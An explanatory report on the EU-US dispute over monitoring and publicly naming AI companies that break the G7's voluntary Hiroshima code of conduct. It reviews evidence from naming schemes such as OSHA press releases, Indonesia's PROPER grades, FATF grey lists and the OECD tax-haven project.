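# Publicly naming AI developers that break voluntary principles, and why the United States resists outside monitoring

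## What naming a company means, and what is in dispute

In October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, was drafting a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union wanted a way to check whether companies followed the code and to publicly name those that did not, while the United States opposed any oversight. Deutsch and Nardelli (2023) reported this in *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, so it is a second-hand account of two bargaining positions.

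### The G7, the OECD and the companies

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part in its meetings but is not counted as a member. The forum has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and a different country chairs it each year. It mostly produces statements that every leader can accept, so a single determined government can keep a sentence out. Japan held the chair in 2023 and ran the AI talks as the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October, the talks produced an 11-point code for developers of advanced AI, the G7 code of conduct. According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the code would complement the AI Act, the binding law that the EU was then finishing for its own market. At the same time, the EU was asking for checks on the voluntary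 code.

The G7 has no staff of its own, so it turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, including all seven G7 countries. The OECD collects statistics, compares national policies and drafts standards that its members apply at home, but it cannot fine a company. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD to develop mechanisms to monitor how organisations that chose to use the code were applying it. The OECD produced a questionnaire, which its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page dates to February 2025. Companies describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

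Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are American. The seven companies that made a first set of safety promises at the White House in July 2023 were all American. The legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct* (2025) mentions ten major firms that pledged to answer the OECD questionnaire, six American and four Japanese. The main non-American frontier developers are Chinese, and China is not in the G7.

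A G7 list of violators would probably consist largely of American companies, and officials from six other countries and the EU would help write it. Those officials have some power without the United States, since the EU in particular can set rules for what these companies sell in Europe. But a joint G7 mechanism needs U.S. agreement, and an inspector turned away from a company's California offices would have to rely mainly on American law.

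### Promises that no law requires

In a leaflet for businesses, Industry Canada (1998) described a voluntary code as a set of commitments that companies or associations make, without legislation requiring them, to influence or control behaviour. Governments or an industry association may write the code, or a single company may write one for itself. Whoever formally accepts it is a signatory.

Under an ordinary safety law, a legislature has already decided who may inspect a company, what counts as a violation and what the penalty is, and the company cannot opt out. A voluntary code often settles none of this. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments "call on" organisations to follow 11 actions. A company that never accepted the code has no obligations under it, and the code provides for no fine, expulsion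 or register of violators if a company accepts it and then ignores it. The governments promise only to develop proposals "to introduce monitoring tools and mechanisms" that help organisations stay accountable.

The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of codes in consumer markets, warned that participants may have little incentive to comply fully when monitoring and enforcement are ineffective. It also described free riders, firms that stay outside a scheme and avoid its costs but still benefit if it persuades governments not to regulate. Industry Canada thought codes alone might be insufficient where a breach could harm health, safety or the environment. If nobody can fine a company for a breach, the obvious remaining threat is to damage its reputation by publishing the breach.

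### From the promise to the published name

Five things have to happen before an official can responsibly announce that a company broke its word.

1. Commitment: the company accepts a stated duty. One example from the G7 code is to publish a transparency report for every significant new release of an advanced AI system.
2. Self-reporting: the company describes its own conduct, and nobody else has yet checked the description.
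3. Outside check: someone other than the company compares the description with what the company did, by reading internal records, interviewing staff or testing the product. Monitoring means that someone does this regularly. An independent audit is an examination by an outside body, which the company may or may not pay and which may or may not publish its results.
4. Finding: the checker reaches a reasoned conclusion that this company did or did not meet this commitment. A fair procedure includes a right of reply, the company's chance to see and answer the finding before anyone else reads it.
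5. Publication: the checker, or whoever employs the checker, makes the finding public with the company's name on it.

Whether anyone can show that a company broke a commitment depends largely on how the commitment is worded. Anyone can check online whether a company published a report on its new model, although people may disagree about whether the release was "significant". Showing that a company failed to "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks", another of the 11 actions, is much harder because the G7 code doesn't say how much research would be enough. Many of the other actions are softened by phrases such as "where appropriate". Even a well-funded inspector with full access could reach firm findings on only some of the code.

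Governments can also accept some of these steps and refuse others. Under the OECD reporting framework, for example, companies commit to the code and report on themselves, and the OECD publishes the reports in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its secretariat verifies that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links open, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The framework includes no outside check of a company's conduct and produces no finding about it.

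Close monitoring is also possible without naming. Inspectors could examine every signatory closely, write to each company in confidence, and tell the public only that four of the fifteen had fallen short. An agency could also name a company without monitoring the signatories as a group. It might investigate one case after an employee went to the press, publish the result, and never check the other signatories. The OECD's study of self-regulation likewise lists monitoring and sanctions as separate features of a successful scheme.

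In 2023 the EU asked for both compliance checks and public naming of companies that broke the principles. A government could have agreed to the checks and refused the naming, but Deutsch and Nardelli reported that the United States rejected both together. It is therefore unclear which it objected to more, or whether it would have accepted confidential checks.

### Four kinds of bad news

People use "naming" loosely for several kinds of announcement that require very different evidence. An invented frontier developer, Varnholt, and an invented voluntary code can illustrate them. Signatories to the code file a report once a year and let outside testers examine each new model before release.

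In one version of events, Varnholt signs the code, releases a model in March and doesn't let the testers in until May. An official body establishes the dates, hears Varnholt's reply (perhaps that the March version was a limited preview) and announces that Varnholt broke its commitment. This is naming in the strict sense, which requires all five steps. Companies have the most reason to contest this kind of announcement because it amounts to an accusation.

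Suppose Varnholt signs and then misses the deadline for its yearly report. That is easy to establish and state publicly, but it reveals little about how carefully the company tests its models. Varnholt may have tested them thoroughly and neglected the paperwork, while a careless competitor filed a polished report on time. Under the OECD's rules, a company that has not reported for over a year may lose its place on the public list of participants, which is a less public penalty than being named on a list of offenders.

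If Varnholt never signs the principles, it has broken no promise, and it may have reasons for staying out that have nothing to do with safety. But a list of signatories exposes it, because readers notice who is missing. *Regulatory Shaming* (Yadin, 2019) describes this as "soft shaming", in which a regulator gives some companies a label or an award and the others are conspicuous for lacking it.

Finally, somebody may score a dozen developers on their testing practices and place Varnholt ninth. A company can be ranked this way without having signed any code. Its position depends on which questions the scorer chooses and how much weight each one gets, and different choices might have put Varnholt fifth. Some company also has to come last, even if they all behave well. Rankings are useful for comparing companies, but ninth place does not establish that Varnholt broke any commitment.

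A newspaper could run all four stories under the headline "Varnholt faces criticism over AI safety", and readers might well not tell them apart. The official vocabulary does not help much, since regulators generally prefer the more neutral "disclosure" to the controversial phrase "naming and shaming", as *Naming and Shaming in Regulatory Enforcement* (2012) points out. Yadin distinguishes disclosure from shaming by how much condemnation the message carries. Disclosure gives people facts for a decision, such as the grams of trans fat in a snack, and leaves the judgement to them. Shaming adds the regulator's disapproval and invites others to act on it. By that test, a bare table of who has filed a report is closer to disclosure, a finding of breach is closer to shaming, and rankings are somewhere in between. *Colouring outside the lines* (2025) contends that officials often present government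 blacklists and ranked lists as mere transparency when the lists target a company's reputation.

### Through whom publication can hurt

Publishing a company's name does it no damage unless somebody reacts. Van Erp's *Shaming and Compliance* divides the process into separate stages. Naming means detecting an offence, attributing it to a company and disclosing it. Blaming means the news reaches an audience. Shaming is the audience's condemnation and the company's resulting loss of standing and opportunities. Only then might the company change its conduct. The process can fail at any stage. The press may ignore the announcement, or people may read it and see nothing wrong. Yadin adds that even an audience that agrees with the regulator must be willing to act, so the outcome depends heavily on who the audience is.

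Customers can stop buying. A frontier developer's customers include members of the public with monthly subscriptions, who can switch fairly easily, and companies and government departments that build the developer's models into their own work. Large buyers can write conditions into a contract, such as proof of outside testing. But a broken safety promise does not necessarily make the product worse for the person using it, so a customer may still prefer Varnholt's model while disapproving of its late testing.

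Investors can sell their shares or decline to put in more money. They have a clear motive to do so when the misconduct threatens the company's earnings, and a weaker one when the harm falls on outsiders. Van Erp also finds this difference in research on share prices. Much of the harm that AI safety commitments cover, such as harm from criminals misusing a model, would fall first on people who own no part of the company.

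Employees can quit or complain from inside, and recruits can turn down job offers. Yadin gives this audience particular weight. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of her argument, a company's reputation suffers more when its own staff risk their livelihoods to object. Pressure from employees may matter more in AI than in most industries, because frontier developers compete for a fairly small pool of researchers, who can often leave one developer for another.

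Regulators may respond to bad publicity by directing more of their enforcement effort at the company. They may do so even though the code is not legally binding, because a company that neglected a voluntary promise about security, for example, may also have neglected a legal duty about personal data.

In the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can also act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers. According to the legal commentary on the White House promises of July 2023, this covers voluntary principles, and the promise may appear in a blog post or a public forum as well as in a contract. The FTC considers the overall impression the promise would leave on a reasonable consumer, so careful wording gives a company only limited protection. The agency had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply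 with voluntary data-transfer programmes between the United States and Europe. Later, in a warning quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the FTC told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes a proposed policy statement, published that July and still open to change, in which the agency said that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception.

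European Union law has a similar rule with stricter conditions. *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) treats breaking a code of conduct as misleading consumers if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the company tells customers that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

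If Varnholt had written on its website that outside testers examine every model before release, that would have been a firm, verifiable promise. A statement that it "prioritises safety research" would be much harder to enforce. A published finding about the March release would give a regulator or a customer's lawyer most of the facts for a case, but they would still have to show that the promise mattered to buyers.

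## How national regulators have used publicity, 1986 to 2025

Most of the evidence on whether publicity changes company behaviour comes from national authorities that already had legal powers over the companies they wrote about. Some published raw figures, while others published grades or the names of offenders. The results ranged from large improvements in safety to worse care for very sick patients.

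### The US Toxics Release Inventory

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Manufacturing plants that emit more than a threshold amount of any listed toxic substance must report the quantity to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which puts the figures in a public database. The inventory is a form of disclosure and contains no findings of breach, so a plant can appear in it every year without breaking any law.

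The EPA released the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether they were news to journalists and investors by comparing each company's share price after the release with the price predicted from general market movements. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to get press coverage, and the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the first day. Investors had evidently learned something, but they may have been worried about lawsuits and clean-up bills rather than the people living near the plants.

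Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell furthest on the day their emissions were published later cut emissions more than other companies in the same industry. This is consistent with investors putting pressure on managers, but companies with alarmingly high emissions may also have had the most cheap cuts available, and might have made them anyway.

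The EPA reported that releases fell by about 43% over the inventory's first eleven years. It is hard to say how much of this came from publication. The reporting duty was national, so there was no obvious comparison group of similar plants, and other environmental rules tightened during the same period. Plants also estimate their own releases, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure even if actual releases stay the same. As late as 2005, the research consisted mainly of share-price studies, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a US Census Bureau working paper on oil refineries. Homebuyers seem to have responded less than investors. In Massachusetts, large declines in reported releases raised house prices by no more than about 0.5%.

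### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

From May 2009, regional offices of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, were supposed to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The release named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

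Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how press releases affected other employers. He used a regression discontinuity design, comparing cases just below and just above the fine threshold for a press release. Whether an inspector's fines add up to $39,000 or $41,000 is partly luck, so employers on either side of the line should otherwise be much alike, but the one above it is far more likely to end up in the newspaper. Simply comparing places that had a press release with places that didn't would be misleading, because the worst offenders differ from everyone else and may be clustered together.

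Johnson then checked what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. According to the article's appendix, they found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection when the first employer's fine had been just above the threshold. But OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual release, about 1.7 fewer violations. The average without a release was 2.3, so this is a fall of 73%. The margin of error is wide, and the true fall could be as small as 20%.

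The design holds up well. OSHA had told only its own staff about the threshold, so employers had little chance to negotiate their fines down to just below it. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) found no cluster of fines there. When he repeated the analysis with made-up thresholds, the effect disappeared. Releases also had no detectable effect on nearby employers in other industries, who were less likely to see them or think them relevant. In the draft, a fine above the threshold was also followed by 47% fewer inspections triggered by deaths or serious accidents at neighbouring workplaces.

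The best-known number from this research is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The draft had put it at "at least 40". The estimated effect on close neighbours was 73% in both versions, and the main change was the area Johnson counted. The draft's figure covered about 20 later inspections within 5 kilometres. The later one, as he explained to a trade magazine in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), covered about 311 inspections within 50 kilometres, where a release reduced violations by around 30%. He took the effect of an ordinary inspection from earlier research, which had found 48% fewer violations when inspectors returned to the same workplace. The sum is then:

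311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194

That is close to 210, and rounding could explain the difference. But the 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 52%, which would put the answer anywhere between about 50 and 340 inspections. The comparison also includes a press release's effect on the neighbours, but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If ordinary inspections also make the neighbours more careful, 210 is too high. And OSHA can't issue a release without first doing an inspection, so publicity makes inspectors more effective but does not replace them.

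The evidence about the named employers is weaker. Inspectors who returned to workplaces fined just above the cutoff for publicity found 1.4 fewer violations than at workplaces fined just below it, but this estimate rests on only 468 inspections. When Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the estimate fell by more than half and could easily have been due to chance. Most of the measured benefit came from the many other employers who read about the named ones, and a code with a dozen signatories has far fewer other companies to influence.

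Workers seem to have been the audience that mattered. A fine above the threshold led to 0.46 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres in areas where unions were strong, but the effect was almost exactly zero where they were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers only if they have the bargaining power to use it. Similarly, *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry after a press release, with a larger increase in counties that had stronger protections for employees. The additional tips led to more inspections and more detected violations, which is compatible with Johnson's result because he measured violations per inspection.

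Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted these conclusions. He told Safety+Health that too many things affect workplace safety to credit a press release with an improvement, and that any effect would be short-lived. Johnson's comparison of employers on either side of the threshold answers most of the first objection. On the second, Johnson still found fewer violations between two and three years after the fine. Foulke's objection to the threshold is harder to answer, because an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 fine got no press release, even though it might have had the bigger safety problem.

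The policy was also easy to suspend, since it was only an internal instruction. OSHA announced no new enforcement cases in the first months of the Trump administration in 2017, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*. Eric Conn, a lawyer who defended companies against OSHA, said the earlier releases all "were intended to embarrass". Releases naming violators later returned, and the agency's *News Releases* page lists them regularly from April 2025 to August 2026, under the second Trump administration. Many of the headlines announce fines that the department "proposes". OSHA thus names employers after an inspection has produced findings, but sometimes before any dispute about the penalty is over.

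### Indonesia's colour grades

In the early 1990s, many factories in Indonesia ignored its pollution laws. The country's environmental agency responded with the Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating (PROPER), which gave each factory one of five colours, a rating that newspapers could print without explaining any chemistry. Gold and green were for factories that did better than the law required, blue for those that complied, red for those that fell short of the standard, and black for those that were causing environmental damage.

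The agency graded 187 factories in June 1995, and only about 35% complied. It first praised the best performers publicly and told the others their grades privately, giving them until December to improve before it published those grades too. *Introduction*, a chapter by Afsah, Blackman and colleagues based partly on an interview with the programme's founder, Nabiel Makarim, reports that industry had not believed the agency would go through with the plan and was surprised when it did. The warning gave factories a chance to fix problems, and presumably to point out mistakes, before their grades were published.

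*Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2009) compared factories in the programme with a control group over time. It estimated that PROPER reduced two standard measures of water pollution by about 32%. Both measure how much oxygen the waste uses up as it breaks down, which leaves less for fish. Factories responded immediately, and those with poor records responded most. The control group makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the authority chose which factories to grade, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture. The study also relied on emissions figures that factories reported themselves, and publicly graded factories had a reason to report low ones.

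The programme's own compliance rates should be read more cautiously. The rate in the pilot group rose from 35% to 51% by March 1997, according to Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*. *Environmental Regulation and Public Disclosure*, a book about PROPER, gives a rate as high as 70% for 2011. But the programme collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis and was later revived. By 2012 it covered 1,317 companies, some of which had volunteered. Companies that volunteer for a public grade probably expect a good one, so the 1997 and 2011 rates come from rather different groups.

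It is also unclear how much of the improvement depended on publicity. *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* (Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda, 2004) surveyed participating factories and found that a key effect of PROPER was to give managers better information about their own plants' emissions. A confidential inspection report could provide the same information, but managers might have ignored it if they had not expected to see their grade in the newspaper.

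### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so that surgeons who took the hardest cases would not look like the worst. But no formula captures everything a surgeon can see at the bedside, so surgeons can protect their published rates by refusing to operate on patients who look more fragile than their records suggest.

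Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used national records of elderly patients covered by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Because data on surgery patients alone would leave out those whom surgeons turned away, they also followed all patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery.

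After publication began, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before relative to all heart attack patients. This suggests that hospitals were choosing easier cases. Patients were also better matched to hospitals suited to their condition, but overall, spending went up and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The study covered only elderly patients and the first few years of publication, and hospitals may have adapted later. The researchers also could not observe a surgeon turning someone away, so they had to infer it from who received treatment.

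The published death rates could improve while patients as a group did worse. A frontier developer graded on the share of safety tests its models pass could similarly improve its score without making its models safer, if it can choose the tests or decide which models count as new releases.

### The British plan to name firms under investigation

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, rarely comments on an investigation before it ends. Under a policy dating from 2001, it names a firm earlier only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed replacing that test with a broader one that would let it name a firm at the start of an investigation if this served the public interest. The firm would get 24 hours' notice (Jones, 2025, *House of Lords committee tells FCA not to proceed*).

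The FCA gave its reasons for greater transparency about its investigations in *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025). It said that customers could protect themselves sooner, other firms could correct similar mistakes, witnesses and whistleblowers might come forward, and Parliament could see whether the regulator was doing its job. A parliamentary committee had recommended more transparency after an investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme. Consumer groups and whistleblower advocates supported the plan.

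Financial firms objected that the public would treat an investigation as proof of guilt. A small firm could lose its customers and funding before the FCA had found anything, and being cleared later would not bring them back. The FCA's own record strongly supported this argument. UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025) sets out the objections of a House of Lords committee, which noted that investigations lasted around three to four years on average and that 56% ended without further action. The committee also criticised the FCA for refusing to publish a cost-benefit analysis.

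The FCA responded with data showing that announcing regulatory action often had no effect on a firm's share price, and that effects typically appeared when the announcement included a likely cost, such as compensation for customers. It also said that it had become faster and more selective, and that no investigation of a regulated firm opened since April 2023 had closed without action. Many of those investigations would still have been open, however, and could still have closed without action. In November 2024 the FCA offered a compromise in *CP24/2, Part 2* (2024), which made the likely harm to the firm central to each decision, but most of the industry remained opposed.

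In March 2025 the FCA gave up the broader test for regulated firms, citing a lack of consensus. Most responses to its consultation came from the industry it might have named. Firms, trade bodies and professional advisers sent 104 of the 133 responses in the first round and 61 of the 65 in the second. The FCA kept some of its plan, and since June 2025 it has been able to name firms suspected of operating without authorisation, confirm investigations that the firm or a public body has already disclosed, and describe cases without identifying anyone. About two thirds of second-round respondents supported anonymous announcements, and more than half of that support came from industry bodies.

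Even under the old test, the FCA was able to name The Claims Protection Agency, a company that handles complaints about car loans. Hogan Lovells' *UK FCA publicly names firm under investigation* called this the first such case since the retreat. The company went to court to stop the announcement. According to Insurance Times, the High Court dismissed its challenge in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that December.

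The FCA's retreat shows how much harder publicity is to defend when a regulator names a firm before establishing a violation. OSHA published violations that an inspector had already documented, whereas the FCA wanted to publish suspicions, many of which, by its own figures, led to no action. The retreat provides no evidence about whether naming improves conduct, because the FCA never put the broader test into practice.

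### What the successful schemes shared

The inventory, OSHA's press releases and PROPER all used measurable standards, such as the weight of a chemical a plant emits or whether a platform has a guardrail. The surgery report cards were measurable too, so precision is not enough if the people being measured can change which cases count. Only the more precisely worded actions in the G7 code could be measured this way.

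Each scheme also relied on legal powers to get its information. OSHA's inspectors can enter a workplace, and Indonesia could compel the factories it selected to take part. The Toxics Release Inventory is the weakest case because companies produce their own figures, but the law requires them to report and they risk a penalty if they don't. A body monitoring voluntary principles would need signatories to agree to comparable access, and a signatory could withdraw its agreement when the findings became embarrassing. International lists of countries and multinationals have the same problem, as do many industry codes.

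The last condition was an audience with some power over the company. Investors could sell shares in a polluter, and unionised workers could press an employer for safer conditions. Johnson found almost no effect where unions were weak, so publicity may also have little effect on frontier AI developers, few of whose employees belong to a union. The threat of researchers leaving might put similar pressure on these companies, but that cannot be determined from Johnson's data on factories and building sites.

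## International lists and the American response to them, 1998 to 2025

Unlike national regulators, international bodies can rarely force anyone to open their records, but three international systems have published names. The United States took part in all three. It championed one, turned against much of another, and runs its part of the third without saying whether a company broke the rules.

### The money-laundering lists

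The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989, works against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations describe the laws and enforcement a country should have, and since 2000 it has published lists of countries that fall short. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) describe how a country gets onto these lists.

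A small team of legal, law-enforcement and financial experts visits the country and grades both its laws against each recommendation and how well the system works in practice. The process often takes more than a year, and the government can dispute the draft before the assessing body adopts it. A country with poor grades then has a year to fix the main problems. If it doesn't, the FATF works out an action plan with it. A government that commits to the plan goes on the "grey list", while one that refuses goes on the blacklist, and the FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks and countermeasures to it. Countries leave the grey list by completing their plans, as Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa did in October 2025, according to FATF (2025). The FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list the following June (FATF, 2026).

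A country that refuses to take part in the FATF's network, or to let it publish an assessment on time, can face a review for that reason alone. Under most voluntary codes, staying out would help a country avoid scrutiny.

The grey list carries no formal restrictions, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank. The harm comes from banks, which may drop customers in a listed country to avoid the cost of checking them, and from investors who use the listing as a quick guide to risk.

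Kida and Paetzold tried to measure that harm using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Capital flows also depend on many other things, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, so the researchers started with 2,842 candidate variables. They used lasso, a form of regression that discards variables that add little, to select those that predicted capital flows and, separately, those that predicted a listing, then controlled for both sets. Around a listing, capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%.

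That estimate probably overstates the effect of the announcement itself. It covers the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after, because investors may see the listing coming. When the researchers allowed only one quarter on either side, the fall shrank to 4.8%. A country about to be listed may have other troubles that deter investors, and a wider window picks up more of them. Inflows also tended to recover after the first drop. The main estimate leaves out four quarters of data after each listing to avoid that recovery, so it describes an initial shock better than a lasting loss.

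Other research mostly finds smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold mention an earlier study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect on bank flows, and another of Latin America and the Caribbean that found foreign direct investment fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP. A study of payment records found that the rest of the world sent listed countries 7% to 10% fewer payments, and another study found that bank inflows fell by around 15%. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* uses the exact publication dates of FATF decisions in one of its two methods, and estimates that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Listing seems to cost countries money, but how much is uncertain.

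Listing may push countries to pass laws without making them enforce those laws. Four of the 15 jurisdictions on the first list, including the Cayman Islands and Panama, got off it within a year, but in the early 2000s the FATF mainly checked whether a country had the right laws. Kida and Paetzold note that after the FATF began to put more weight on results in 2012 and 2013, countries that had left the list by reforming their laws could be put back on it for failing to apply them. Panama returned to the list in 2014.

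The American government welcomed the FATF's first list. In June 2000, *Statement by Treasury Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Regarding FATF Announcement* called it a "landmark step" and said that American financial institutions should use it in their own checks. The United States had promised in its money-laundering strategy that March to identify countries that fell below international standards. It had also helped found the FATF, and it is not among the more than 70 jurisdictions that Kida and Paetzold record as listed between 2000 and 2017.

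### The tax havens and Paul O'Neill

In the same month, June 2000, the OECD published its own list, which named 35 tax havens. Under criteria it had set in 1998 as part of a project against "harmful tax practices", a tax haven was a jurisdiction that charged little or no tax on easily moved income, and that also kept its rules secret, refused to exchange information, or let companies register without doing any real business there. The OECD also identified 47 potentially harmful tax regimes in its own member countries. The havens had a year to promise reforms. Any that refused would go on a second list, of "uncooperative" havens, and might face coordinated penalties from OECD members.

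Under President Clinton, the United States helped lead this work and co-chaired the OECD forum that ran the project. In *Treasury Welcomes OECD Report on Harmful Tax Competition Havens*, Summers called the identification of havens "a crucial step". The threat of listing had some early success, as six jurisdictions stayed off the list by promising reforms before it was published.

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 with a plan for large tax cuts. His Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, at first signed a G7 statement supporting the OECD project, according to an article published by the Tax Justice Network, although he also said parts of it were under review. In May he attacked the project in the Washington Times. The Royal Gazette's *Row erupts over OECD hit list* quotes him as troubled by the premise that "low tax rates are somehow suspect" and by the idea that any group of countries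 should interfere in another's tax system. He also called the project "too broad" and out of line with the administration's tax priorities.

An OECD spokesman told the newspaper that this was "nonsense", because the project did not oppose low tax rates as such. The Cayman Islands, for example, had promised to exchange information and stayed off the list even though their income tax rate was zero. But O'Neill's complaint had some basis in the OECD's own reports. In his *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs* that July, he cited passages that condemned low-tax countries for "poaching" other countries' tax base, even if they did nothing to help anyone cheat.

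He gave the senators several other reasons. He said competition over tax forces governments to be efficient. The test of "no substantial activities" was so unclear that the OECD had struggled to apply it. He thought the timetable was unfair because the havens would face penalties from July 2001, while OECD members with similar practices were safe until at least April 2003. He distrusted lists in general, which he said were hard to draw up and maintain and tended to become controversial.

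*The Irish Times' US pulls out of OECD tax controls* reported that the United States had ended its role in the project. The official record shows something less dramatic. American officials stayed in the talks and won three changes:

- Havens would face penalties no earlier than comparable OECD members.
- The OECD dropped the "no substantial activities" test when deciding which havens were uncooperative.
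- Havens had until 30 November 2001, four months longer, to make their promises.

O'Neill acknowledged that other governments had supported these changes, and the whole G7 had wanted the first. But the OECD's *The 2001 Progress Report* (2001) records in a footnote that Belgium and Portugal abstained, and that Luxembourg thought the project had moved further from its goal of combating harmful tax competition.

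The remaining requirements were mainly to hand over information about a specific taxpayer when another government asked for it and to remove obstacles such as strict bank secrecy. The OECD could still list a jurisdiction that refused, though O'Neill wanted penalties kept as a last resort. He preferred bilateral agreements and later signed one covering the Cayman Islands, as the US Treasury's *Treasury Secretary O'Neill's Signing Ceremony Statement* records.

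Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the July hearing, thought this underrated the threat of being listed. In the transcript, published by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations as *What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?* (2001), he said the Cayman Islands had flatly rejected information exchange for years and accepted it only to avoid the list and its penalties. The United States had been signing such agreements since the 1980s, but had them with only five of the jurisdictions named in 2000. That record supports Levin's view, but it doesn't settle the argument over tax rates, because a list that covered only secrecy could have applied the same pressure.

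The hearing also showed that the project touched American interests. When Levin mentioned the OECD's list, O'Neill added, "Including the U.S. Virgin Islands", which are American territory. He remarked that the United States did not tax interest earned there by foreigners, or notify their governments without a treaty, and wondered how this looked from the other side. He did not give either fact as a reason for changing the policy. Still, a government has an additional motive to object to a broad definition if that definition might cover its own practices.

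### Complaints against companies

Both of those systems name countries or territories. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are much closer to the AI case because they concern companies. Accountability Counsel's *OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and the United States National Contact Point* (2017) explains that they are voluntary recommendations on subjects that include employment, the environment, bribery and consumer interests. Each government that adheres to the Guidelines must set up a national contact point, an office that promotes them and handles complaints about companies. The OECD's own rules, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2010), forbid the responsible committee to "reach conclusions on the conduct of individual enterprises".

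A Danish case shows how much a contact point can do. In 2014 two campaign groups, Clean Clothes Campaign Denmark and Active Consumers, complained about the clothing company PWT Group's dealings with its supplier New Wave Style. The OECD's *Guide for National Contact Points on issuing Recommendations and Determinations* (2019) covers the case and the procedure.

A contact point first decides whether a complaint deserves a closer look. Contact points turned away 103 of the 211 cases in the guide's sample. If the Danish office accepts a complaint, it encourages the two sides to settle the matter themselves within two and a half months of the date it received the complaint. If they don't, it investigates. The documents PWT submitted contained no evidence that it had used checklists or similar tools to look for risks when it visited the supplier. In 2016 the contact point found that PWT's checks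 did not meet the Guidelines, and that PWT had failed to demand that New Wave Style protect its workers' basic rights. The contact point published the finding, naming PWT, and issued a follow-up statement in January 2018.

PWT was not fined. The Danish government judged it against recommendations that governments had addressed to multinationals in general, which PWT had never needed to sign. This goes further than naming a company that broke its own promise, because a company cannot avoid being named by declining to make a promise.

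The American contact point, part of the State Department, handled a comparable complaint differently. In 2012 it received a case about American Sugar Refiners and an agricultural investment in Cambodia. Its final statement identified the campaigners and the company but did not conclude whether the company had breached the Guidelines. It recommended that the company consider the issues the campaigners had raised and review its human rights policy, perhaps with outside help.

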